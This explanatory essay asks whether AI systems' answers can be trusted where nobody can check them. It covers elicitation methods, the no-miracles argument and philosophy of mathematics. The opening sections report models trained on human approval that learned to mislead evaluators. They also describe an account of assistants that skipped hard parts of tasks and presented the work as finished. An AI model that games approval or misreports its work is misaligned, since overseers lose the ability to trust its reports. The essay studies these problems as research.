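| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
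| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

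These numbers may not be reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They call their own experimental evidence partial, but they think the bugs alone put the conclusions in doubt. The incentive in the approval formula doesn't depend on this study, but the size of its effect in properly run training remains uncertain.

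Other evidence suggests that people approve wrong answers for bad reasons. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept convincing errors.

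In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes his own experience of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long tasks that were hard to check. The models often skipped the difficult parts and then presented the work as finished. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't. The information was evidently available to the models, at least once he asked, but their reports omitted it. Greenblatt attributes this to the rewards used in training on tasks that are hard to grade.

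Using a second AI system as a reviewer helped Greenblatt only partly. Runs in which the system cheated and overstated its results achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. Greenblatt didn't measure how often this happened. He notes that his tasks were unusually difficult and that poor ability might explain some of the failures. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

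Developers can train models not to give false reports. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested remedies on models that produce statements they "believe" to be false. The most effective were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception. But to show that a remedy works, a tester has to know both the true answer and whether the model had worked it out, which is rarely possible on an open question.

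### Looking for the answer inside the model

If people's judgements distort what a model reports, one alternative is to look for the answer in its internal activity without using human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe sees each statement twice, once marked true and once marked false, and gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

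$$\bigl(p_+ + p_- - 1\bigr)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.01 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

The formula has no term for truth. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same loss, so a probe that systematically picks out falsehoods does as well as one that picks out truths. A probe for what most people believe can also reach a low loss, because people who accept a statement usually reject its denial. Farquhar and colleagues argued more generally in 2023 that many prominent features other than knowledge satisfy such consistency conditions.

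More consistency checks would help only where the questions are logically related. A hundred logically unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ consistent sets of answers, and only one of those sets is entirely right. Even closely connected answers, such as the details of an alibi, can be consistent with one another and still be false.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second condition, that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives a set of labelled examples D the score

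$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

x_i is an example, such as a claim, and y_i is its label, such as "true". P is the probability a pretrained model assigns to the label after seeing all the other labelled examples, I is the number of contradictions, and α is a weight. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could get a high score by labelling everything "true".

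The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor set of labels. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. They compared this with CCS and with training on labels from outside:

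| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

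The CCS figures are generous because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layer of the network and decide which end of the probe meant "true". Human judges were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the model's labels were much better than theirs would have been. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with the company's human labels, but lower on maths and coding. Another model did the scoring, so the scores don't directly measure truth.

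Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected ICM to fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't include this rule in the model's input. ICM did no better than guessing, because the rule doesn't match anything the model had learned about what makes a poem good. The method can recover only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the benchmark data was in the pretraining data for Llama, the model used for most of the results, although they give some evidence against this.

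*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can improve accuracy. Of the many consistent sets of answers, they favour those to which the pretrained model gives the highest probability as a whole. Pretraining therefore guides the choice of answers in place of labels. This helps if the pretraining text has made the true answers the most probable set, but another set could score higher. Suppose the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.90 when all the labels follow the truth, and 0.95 when they all follow popular belief. The sums of logarithms are −10.5 and −5.1, so ICM would select the labels that follow popular belief, provided that neither set contains contradictions.

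The benchmarks may also have been unusually favourable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested standard methods on three kinds of dataset, in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, true and false cases were unbalanced, or some questions had no clear answer for the model to give. None of the methods performed reliably on any of the three, including those that train on easy questions, and combining methods helped only partly. Open questions in science and ethics could easily have all three features, and without an answer key a user couldn't tell that a method had found the wrong pattern.

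### What keeps a report tied to the truth

An explanation of accurate output therefore needs to cover both how the system became able to find the answer and why it reports that answer. The second part is simple for AlphaFold, which learned from measured structures, because training gave no extra reward to a structure that merely looked right to a biochemist. A sound proof checker likewise rejects an invalid proof, however confidently it is written. There is no such safeguard when people rate a legal memorandum by reading it, even if the model that wrote it has learned every relevant case.

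Known answers are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because people wrote many of the answer keys. A model could learn to give the answers those people would give. Its answers would then differ from a truthful model's only on the questions those people would get wrong.

A user can sometimes check a model's claim without assuming the model is honest. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random will expose the problem at least 2% of the time, whatever the model argues, and repeated checks raise the odds. The method requires knowing the minimum chance that each check will catch a false claim, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a long legal or philosophical argument.

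## Does success show that a system represents the world correctly?

AlphaFold predicted many protein structures before it had access to the measurements, so it seems to have learned something true about how proteins fold. If it has, its predictions for proteins that nobody will ever measure also deserve some trust. Philosophers of science have long debated whether the success of a scientific theory is likewise a reason to think it is true.

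Established scientific theories predict an enormous number of observations correctly. According to the no-miracles argument, which goes back to a short passage by Hilary Putnam in 1975, this success would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong about the world. In Dieks's summary of the argument, it is what we should expect if they are true or close to the truth. Scientific realists conclude that the theories are at least approximately true. Anti-realists reply that a theory can predict observations correctly and still be wrong about things nobody can observe.

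In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the no miracles argument for scientific theories should accept a similar one for AI systems. The premises of the AI version are that a system which accurately represents its subject will probably predict well, and that a system which doesn't probably won't. The conclusion is that a system that predicts well probably represents its subject accurately. For example, if AlphaFold's internal hypotheses broke the rules of geometry, it is hard to see how it could predict protein structures correctly. They don't claim that either argument is sound, only that if one is, so is the other.

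### What could be accurate inside a network?

A theory consists of statements, which can be true or false, but a trained network consists of numbers. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore replace approximate truth with accuracy. They compare a network to a map, which can show a river in the right place or the wrong one even though it isn't a sentence. They leave open how accurate a successful system must be.

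Some philosophers deny that a network represents anything by itself. Ronald Giere argued that any two things are similar in some respect, so a person has to specify which similarities between a model and the world matter. Nobody has done this for AlphaFold's millions of numbers. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that on the leading naturalistic theories of mind, brain states represent things because of their causes, structure or function, without anyone assigning them a meaning. A network's states could represent things in the same way. One part of AlphaFold estimates which residues of a protein lie close together, and a later part uses these estimates to build the structure. If the estimates were systematically wrong, the final structures would be less accurate.

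Success is better evidence that a system is accurate as a whole than that any one part of it is. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He used Newton's laws, but also the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of planets that is badly wrong for Neptune. Rowbottom and colleagues use the case to show that a prediction can succeed even though one of its assumptions is false. This matters for answers that nobody has checked, because the next answer may depend mainly on the false assumption.

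In *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) still finds that generic networks, built with few theoretical constraints, fall short of what scientific representation requires. Rowbottom himself later raised doubts in a talk called *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), he and his colleagues revised their conclusion and now argue that success supports the existence of quasi-representations, which would be representations if they were about something.

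Their example is GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 forecasting targets. Suppose some pattern of activity in GraphCast rises and falls with the strength of a storm, and the forecast depends on it. That pattern could be a quasi-representation even if philosophers never agree on whether it is about the storm. Calling it a quasi-representation is a weaker claim than calling it a representation, so it is easier to support, and even an anti-realist can accept it.

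The 2026 paper addresses the worry that a claim this weak could be trivial. GraphCast's output matches tomorrow's weather whenever its forecast is right. If that match were enough for a quasi-representation, every successful system would have one by definition, and having one would not explain the success. The match can explain the success only if it lies in something the network uses to produce its forecasts. A user deciding whether to trust the next forecast needs to know whether that match will persist in new weather, and can leave open whether what the network uses is about the weather.

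### Isn't success just the result of selection?

Bas van Fraassen, an anti-realist, proposed in 1980 that the success of science is no miracle because unsuccessful theories don't survive. Training looks like an even clearer case of selection. An algorithm adjusts each network's numbers until the network predicts well, and developers then release the best of several networks, so it is hardly surprising that the released networks are good at predicting.

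Rowbottom and colleagues borrow a reply from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. Strict qualifying rules explain why Wimbledon finalists are great players, but not why these particular people play so well. To explain that, we would have to describe their technique and fitness. Similarly, training explains how we came to have a successful network, but not what makes the network succeed. They add that AlphaFold would predict just as well if it had come into existence fully formed, without training.

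Selection fully explains a system's success only on the cases used to select it. If 1,024 programs each predict a different sequence of results for ten coin tosses, one of them is certain to get all ten right, but it has only a 50% chance of predicting the eleventh. If it also predicted the next ten correctly, a 1 in 1,024 chance, we would start looking at how it works. AlphaFold's success at CASP was also on new cases, because its developers couldn't use the unpublished structures to choose among versions.

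Many benchmark results are weaker evidence. Scorzato points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that if developers have read articles that used a test set, it may have influenced their designs. If it has, a high score is partly a result of selecting designs that do well on that test set.

A system's training history also helps us decide how far to trust the system, even if it doesn't explain how the system works. Similarly, Wimbledon finalists have just won six matches on grass, which is better evidence about how they play on grass than on clay.

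### The missing base rate

Suppose 1% of candidate models capture the real structure of some subject. Those models pass a certain test 95% of the time, while the others pass it 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 candidates, 95 of the 100 models that capture the structure pass, and so do 495 of the other 9,900. A model that passes therefore has only a 95 in 590 chance, or 16%, of capturing the structure.

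Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy. Its premises cover how often accurate and inaccurate theories succeed, but not how common accurate theories were to begin with. A realist can't assume that accurate theories are common, because that is part of what anti-realists dispute.

More tests can make up for a low base rate. After n independent passes, the odds that the model is accurate are

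$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{n}$$

which comes to a probability of about 78% after two passes and 99% after three. But the passes have to be independent. If the 495 inaccurate models passed by using a shortcut, and the shortcut works on the second test as well, perhaps 90% of them will pass again. The probability then rises only from 16% to 17%.

Dawid and Hartmann (2018), in *The no miracles argument without the base rate fallacy*, show that Howson's objection applies to only one version of the argument. Another version starts from how often theories in a whole field succeed, and this is the one that Rowbottom and colleagues adapt for AI. Let f be the share of candidates that succeed, h the success rate of the accurate ones and l that of the others. The base rate b then follows:

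$$f = b\,h + (1-b)\,l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{f-l}{h-l}$$

In their example, h is 90%, l is 10% and f is 30%. The base rate is then 25%, and a successful candidate has a 75% chance of being accurate.

Researchers can count successes, but they can't directly measure l, the rate at which inaccurate models succeed, and the chance that a successful candidate is accurate depends heavily on it. If l were 25% instead of 10%, that chance would fall from 75% to 23%. The count of successes may also be wrong, because, as Scorzato notes, researchers are much more likely to publish successful applications of machine learning than failures. If l were 10% but the true success rate were 15% rather than the apparent 30%, the chance would fall from 75% to about 38%.

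Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, rejects the objection for a different reason, which is that it wrongly assumes we draw theories at random from a population. Developers don't draw networks at random either. AlphaFold's designers built in geometric constraints and the principle that related proteins fold in similar ways, so its chance of capturing real structure was presumably much higher than an arbitrary network's. Nobody knows how much higher, though, and this reply is weaker for general-purpose language models, whose developers build in less knowledge of any particular subject.

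### Clever Hans and his opposite

The argument also works only if systems that misrepresent their subject rarely predict well. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, answered arithmetic questions correctly by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to cues that his questioners gave unintentionally. The networks that used markers on X-rays to detect COVID-19 succeeded in a similar way, but their accuracy fell on images from new hospitals.

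Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the opposite possibility, that a network may succeed by using features that hold for new cases but for which people have no concept. Its answers then deserve trust, although nobody can explain what they are based on. From outside, this "actually smart Hans" can look like a "clever Hans", a network that relies on shortcuts, because both score highly and use features that no expert would have thought of. An expert who finds an unfamiliar feature inside a network therefore can't conclude that it is a shortcut.

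Planetary orbits are a good test of what a successful network has learned, because physicists know the right answer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the positions of orbiting planets. It predicted trajectories accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. The implied law also changed with the part of the data they used. They conclude that the model had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why this failure occurs and compares such a model to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits without the laws of force that Newton later supplied.

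A simple calculation shows when the difference would matter to a user. If a planet's average distance from its star is a (in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun) and the star has M times the mass of the Sun, the planet's year in Earth years is very nearly

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{a^3}{M}}$$

A system that had seen only our own planets could leave out the star's mass, M, and still predict the length of each planet's year correctly, including 1.88 years for Mars. It would also be right about any other planet that astronomers found around the Sun, so further tests within the solar system would not reveal the omission. But for a planet at the Earth's distance from a star twice as heavy as the Sun, it would predict an orbit of 1.00 years when the true figure is 0.71.

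Weather models with similar scores can also differ in their internal behaviour. *FastNet* (2025) compares versions of a model trained with different losses. One combination gave a forecast error very similar to ordinary training's but made the forecasts much more consistent with physics. So we can't tell from GraphCast's record against its rivals alone which kind of model it is.

### Do different models arrive at the same picture?

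*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that the world itself causes this convergence. The paper relates the idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists count as neighbours. Huh and colleagues compare two networks by the overlap between their neighbours. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two networks, the overlap across n items is

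$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_1(i) \cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

If two networks share three of ten neighbours for every item, their overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks overlapped more with one another than the weak ones did. They also gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, when each caption and its photograph were counted as the same item.

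"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that a system trained on many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than one trained on a few, so broadly trained systems have less room to differ from one another. Larger networks may also be more likely to find the best representation.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that some similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the length of the networks' lists of numbers. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because more layers give more chances of a lucky match. Larger networks could therefore seem to converge even if their representations were not becoming more alike.

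To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the similarity many times. If s is the real score and τ is a level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

The correction lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17 if shuffled pairs can easily reach 0.4. The researchers applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were therefore more similar to the vision models in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

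It is still unclear how to interpret this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they use only neighbours or the whole space. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites work in which researchers translated between models' internal spaces using only their geometry, without paired examples. That would be surprising if the models shared only their neighbours.

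Scientific models also provide evidence. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models trained on different datasets represented small molecules in very similar ways, and the strong models agreed closely on inputs like those in their training data. In weather forecasting, preliminary results from Craig's *The physics of AI weather models* suggest that GraphCast and another model, Aurora, share an internal description of the atmosphere.

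But models can also converge because they learned from the same data. GraphCast and Aurora learned from overlapping records of past weather, and any bias in those records could appear in both models. Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' internal structures align but calls the inference from this to an underlying reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations.

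Convergence between a model trained on photographs and one trained on captions is better evidence that they represent the world correctly than convergence between two language models, because photographs aren't copied from what people write. But people choose what to photograph and what to say about it, so the two sources aren't fully independent. Agreement about which things are similar would also mostly help with new cases that fall within the range of familiar ones. Two networks could agree that a new molecule resembles ten known ones and both be wrong about whether it is poisonous.

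### When a record supports an unchecked answer

If new cases come from the same source as the tested ones, a random test is enough to estimate the system's accuracy on them, without the no-miracles argument. The argument would be useful for cases that differ from the tested ones, but how much support it gives there depends on whether the past tests could have exposed a system that had learned the wrong thing.

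For the planetary system, a test on stars of several different masses would do this. A system that ignores mass would fail, so a pass would be strong evidence that the system accounts for mass correctly. It would then be reasonable to trust its answer for a star of untested mass in between, but less reasonable to trust it close to a black hole, where Newton's laws fail. Scorzato observes that those laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists discovered that they don't always hold.

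AlphaFold has passed tests of this kind on ordinary single proteins, since CASP included proteins unlike any with a known structure. Its record therefore gives some support to its predictions for unmeasured proteins, even those that aren't close relatives of measured ones. It doesn't support predictions for proteins that switch between two folds, because AlphaFold mostly failed on these when the second fold was missing from its training data. In many other uses, such as the search for new drugs, researchers test a system's suggestions in the laboratory before relying on them. Scorzato notes that the reliability then comes from the independent check, so what the system represents matters little.

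For a language model, what we can conclude from success also depends on the task. Rowbottom and colleagues' conclusion is about the target of the system's task, and in pretraining the task is to predict text. Success at this is evidence that the model accurately represents what people write, including the myths they repeat. A model that has proved many new lemmas has passed a more relevant test, because it could not have done so just by memorising proofs or repeating popular opinions. Its record is a reason to expect more correct proofs of similar lemmas, but a much weaker reason to believe the zeta-function result, since a model could have learned everything needed for the lemmas and still lack what a problem of that kind requires.

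## Must an explanation of reliability start from a theory of knowledge?

AlphaFold learned about proteins from laboratory measurements, and GraphCast learned about the weather from past observations. A language model that proves theorems has no such contact with its subject, because numbers have no physical effects to measure. Philosophers had already raised the same problem about human mathematicians, asking how their beliefs could be accurate without such contact. They disagree partly about whether we can explain why someone's beliefs are accurate without first saying what knowledge is.

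### From knowledge to reliability

Paul Benacerraf posed the problem in his 1973 paper "Mathematical Truth". He thought that "There is a prime number between 20 and 25" should be true in the same way as "There is a village between Oxford and Reading". The sentence about the village is true if such a village exists, so the sentence about the prime should be true because a certain number, 23, exists. He also wanted mathematics to fit a general account of how people know things. He favoured a causal theory, on which knowing a fact requires a causal link to the things it is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* gives his example of Hermione, who knows that she is holding a black truffle because she sees it. Nobody can see the number 23, and if numbers are abstract objects, which exist outside space and time and have no effects,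 the causal theory implies that nobody knows any arithmetic.

Most philosophers came to blame the causal theory. It seems to rule out knowledge of the future, since tomorrow's events can't cause today's beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who originated the theory, had meant it only for empirical facts. David Lewis thought mathematics refutes it as a general theory, since people obviously know some mathematics.

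In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without mentioning knowledge. He asked why nearly every sentence of this form is true:

$$\text{If most mathematicians accept “}p\text{”, then } p.$$

Proof explains a large part of this. Mathematicians accept most theorems because somebody has derived them from axioms, so what remains is to explain why nearly every sentence of a narrower form is true:

$$\text{If most mathematicians accept “}p\text{” as an axiom, then } p.$$

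Field thought we could also explain why the accepted axioms are consistent with one another, because mathematicians revise them when they find contradictions. But consistent axioms can still be false, and Platonists, who believe that mathematical objects exist independently of us and have no effects, seem unable to explain why the axioms are true of those objects. Field argued that if such an explanation looks impossible even in principle, we have a reason to stop believing in the objects. He concluded that there are no numbers, so "There is a prime number between 20 and 25" is strictly false.

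Clarke-Doane shows in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* that many axioms are not so obvious that our reliability about them needs no explanation. It is close to a truism that two sets with the same members are the same set, but another axiom is that an infinite set exists. The axiom of choice implies that the real numbers have an ordering in which every non-empty collection of them has a first member. The usual ordering lacks this property, because there is no smallest number above zero, and it is consistent with the standard axioms that no formula defines an ordering that has it. The logician George Boolos wrote that one very large set, whose existence follows from the standard axioms, "probably doesn't exist".

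### What would an explanation have to show?

Field's challenge needs an account of what it takes to explain a match between beliefs and facts, but not a theory of knowledge. Clarke-Doane (2016) argues in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that no such account makes the challenge work. Field grants, for the sake of argument, that our mathematical beliefs are true and that we start with some justification for them. He also wants the problem not to arise equally for ordinary perception. Biologists can partly explain why eyesight is reliable, using evolution and the workings of the nervous system, even though they rely on their own eyes to do it. The challenge therefore has to set a standard that eyesight meets and mathematics apparently can't.

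One candidate is that our beliefs should be safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false, given the method that produced them. Smith, in *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics*, illustrates the role of method with someone who checks the time on a well-kept phone but could easily have asked a nearby stranger who likes to lie about the time. The person's belief is still safe, because asking strangers is a different method.

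A true mathematical belief could fail to be safe in two ways. The mathematical facts could easily have been different, or we could easily have believed something else. Most philosophers think mathematical truths are necessary, which rules out the first. As for the second, evolution may have made our simplest mathematical beliefs inevitable, and our theories may be the best way to organise those beliefs. Clarke-Doane admits this is speculative, but it doesn't look impossible in principle, and that is all he still has to show to answer Field's challenge.

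Another candidate is that our beliefs should be sensitive, meaning that we wouldn't have held them if they had been false. Your belief that it is raining is sensitive if you would have noticed a dry street. The belief that 2 + 3 = 5 counts as sensitive automatically, because it couldn't have been false, and on the standard logic of "if it had been" sentences, anything is true of an impossible situation. This seems too easy, and some philosophers don't count every claim about an impossible situation as true. Clarke-Doane replies that ordinary beliefs would then fail the test too, since we would still have believed in cars if, impossibly, atoms arranged like a car had not made up a car.

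Perhaps the mathematical facts should instead help to explain why we believe them. Clarke-Doane thinks a platonist may also be able to show this. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that people evolved to believe that 2 + 3 = 5 because those who thought the answer was 4 would not have survived, and that this is because the answer really is 5. For example, someone who sees two wolves and then three more enter a wood is safer expecting five than four.

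Clarke-Doane draws these points together in a principle called Modal Security, on which new information undermines all our beliefs of some kind only if it gives us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. If the principle is right, Field's challenge fails, because Field gives no such reason. This doesn't show that our mathematical beliefs are true. As Clarke-Doane points out, a religious believer who thinks that truths about God are necessary, and who could not easily have had a different religion, could defend their beliefs in the same way.

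### The machine that got stuck

Clarke-Doane tests the principle on an example that resembles a learned system. A machine labels sentences of logic as valid or invalid, and independent checks have confirmed every label except the last five, which are all "valid". You accept those five because the machine produced them, and you have no other beliefs about which sentences are valid. Then a trustworthy source tells you that the machine was stuck on "valid" for all five.

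You should surely stop relying on those labels. But facts about validity are necessary, and a stuck machine couldn't easily have given a different label, so your five beliefs seem both safe and sensitive. Clarke-Doane replies that the machine could easily have examined an invalid sentence instead and called that valid too. You could therefore easily have had a false belief of the same kind.

Whether your beliefs are safe depends on what counts as the same kind. They are unsafe if the kind is "verdicts on validity", but each is safe if the kind is "verdicts on this very sentence". Clarke-Doane thinks the first grouping is the natural one, but concedes that without a principled reason for it, we may be unable to apply Modal Security. Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, faces a similar old objection called the generality problem. We can describe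 the process that produced any single belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability varies with the description.

When a model that calls every proof correct receives a correct proof, its verdict is true and safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. The model's fault shows only when someone gives it a flawed proof. The safety of a single verdict is therefore almost no help to a user, and a measure of reliability has to cover a range of questions, including some with different correct answers.

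### Is it enough to explain the beliefs?

Baras (2016), in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, reaches a conclusion like Clarke-Doane's by looking at what sort of explanation a striking match calls for. Baras suggests that we want an explanation on which the match was highly probable, or on which it could not easily have failed to happen. Suppose you flip two apparently fair coins 100 times each and they land the same way every time. Hearing that this was a coincidence wouldn't help. Neither would a list of the exact speed and angle of all 200 flips, because it would still be surprising that they combined so neatly. Learning that both coins land heads 58.7% of the time would make the match about 20 times as probable as before, but still extremely improbable.

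For necessary truths, this is surprisingly easy to supply. Let B be the fact that we hold certain mathematical beliefs, M the truth of those beliefs, and E an explanation of why we hold them. If M is necessary, its probability is 1, and so

$$P(B \text{ and } M \mid E) = P(B \mid E)$$

When the facts are necessary, anything that makes the beliefs highly probable makes the match between beliefs and facts equally probable. This doesn't hold for contingent facts. Baras imagines a philosopher whose wishful thinking guarantees that he will believe a yearly anthology will choose his article. Even if the belief turns out to be true, the editors could easily have overlooked the article, so explaining the belief doesn't explain the match.

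Joshua Schechter had objected to this kind of reasoning with an example about the New York subway. Suppose the number of passengers was prime on every day in March. We could explain why each passenger travelled, and the daily totals would follow, but it would still be mysterious that every total was prime. Baras answers that the full list of journeys was extremely improbable, even if each journey was likely. The example includes no explanation that makes the whole list probable.

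That seems right about the subway, but the equation has a more serious limitation. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose developers train a model to assert it every time, with complete confidence. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, and by Baras's standard the training explains why the model is right. But the training would explain equally well why the model was wrong if the conjecture were false. Someone who gives the conjecture a 90% chance before seeing the model's answer should still give it 90% after.

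Baras is defending people against an argument that rests on the assumption that their beliefs are true, so he may make the same assumption in reply, though he worries that this begs the question. But somebody who wants to know whether to trust an answer can't start by assuming it is true.

### Luck without a theory of knowledge

Topey, in *Pragmatic Accounts of Justification, Epistemic Analyticity, and Other Routes to Easy Knowledge*, offers a version of the challenge that fits this case better. You read in a newspaper that Shirley won yesterday's lottery, then get strong evidence that the paper is a novelty item from several years ago. You should give up the belief that she won, because if it were true, that would be luck. Topey generalises this into the Lucky Coincidence Thesis, that nobody can be in good standing in holding a belief while accepting that, if it is true, it is true merely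 by lucky coincidence. The thesis doesn't define knowledge, and people with very different theories of knowledge could accept it.

A safe belief, meaning one that could not easily have been false, can still be true by this kind of luck. Suppose conspirators had rigged the lottery so that Shirley was bound to win, and something had also made you bound to believe the novelty paper. Your belief would be safe, but after learning about the paper you should still regard the belief as no better than a guess.

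It doesn't help either if the claim is necessarily true. Suppose the paper had said instead that every glucose molecule contains 12 hydrogen atoms. That is true, and many philosophers would say it couldn't have been otherwise. But if the novelty paper is your only source, then for all you know the number could be different. The relevant alternatives are the answers you haven't ruled out, whether or not they were really possible.

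Topey also replies that when you say you are looking at a car, you probably aren't taking a position on whether atoms arranged like a car make up a further object. Doubt about that question is then no reason to doubt what you said. If you are taking a position on it, Topey thinks some doubt is appropriate.

In Topey's account, a belief avoids being true by luck only if it is responsive, meaning that it depends in some way on how the relevant part of the world is. Platonists hold that we have no contact with mathematical objects, so on their own theory nothing makes our beliefs respond to them. Topey concludes that platonists can't reasonably keep both their theory and their mathematical beliefs, and recommends giving up the theory. Someone who rejects that conclusion could still find the test of responsiveness useful. The model that always asserts Goldbach's conjecture fails the test, because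 its answer would have been the same whatever the evidence about even numbers. A working proof checker passes, at least in part, because it rejects a proof when a step doesn't follow.

### What training can explain about a mathematical system

No experiment settles how all this applies to a trained system, but Field's two forms suggest an answer. Suppose developers train a model on mathematical texts and then reward it for proofs that a checker accepts. The texts explain how it came to use the usual methods, and the checks explain why it dropped many faulty ones. If rules of inference work the same way in new problems, that explains why its skill carries over. Together these could explain nearly every case of

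$$\text{If the system proves “}p\text{”, then } p \text{ follows from its axioms.}$$

They don't explain why the axioms are true. The system uses those axioms because its training texts and its checker contain them.

Suppose developers build two such systems, identical except that one system's checker includes the axiom of choice and the other's includes its denial. If the rest of standard mathematics is consistent, adding either one keeps it consistent. Both systems could be perfectly confident and have every proof accepted, and training would explain both records equally well. If there is only one universe of sets, as many philosophers believe, then one of the systems is wrong whenever its result depends on the axiom on which they differ, and its developers can't discover this by checking more proofs.

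A proof checker can give a doubtful user only limited confidence in a theorem. A theorem is true if its proof is valid and the axioms are true, so someone who is 99.9% sure of the checker and 95% sure of the axioms can be at least 94.9% sure of the theorem. A perfect checker would raise this minimum to only 95%.

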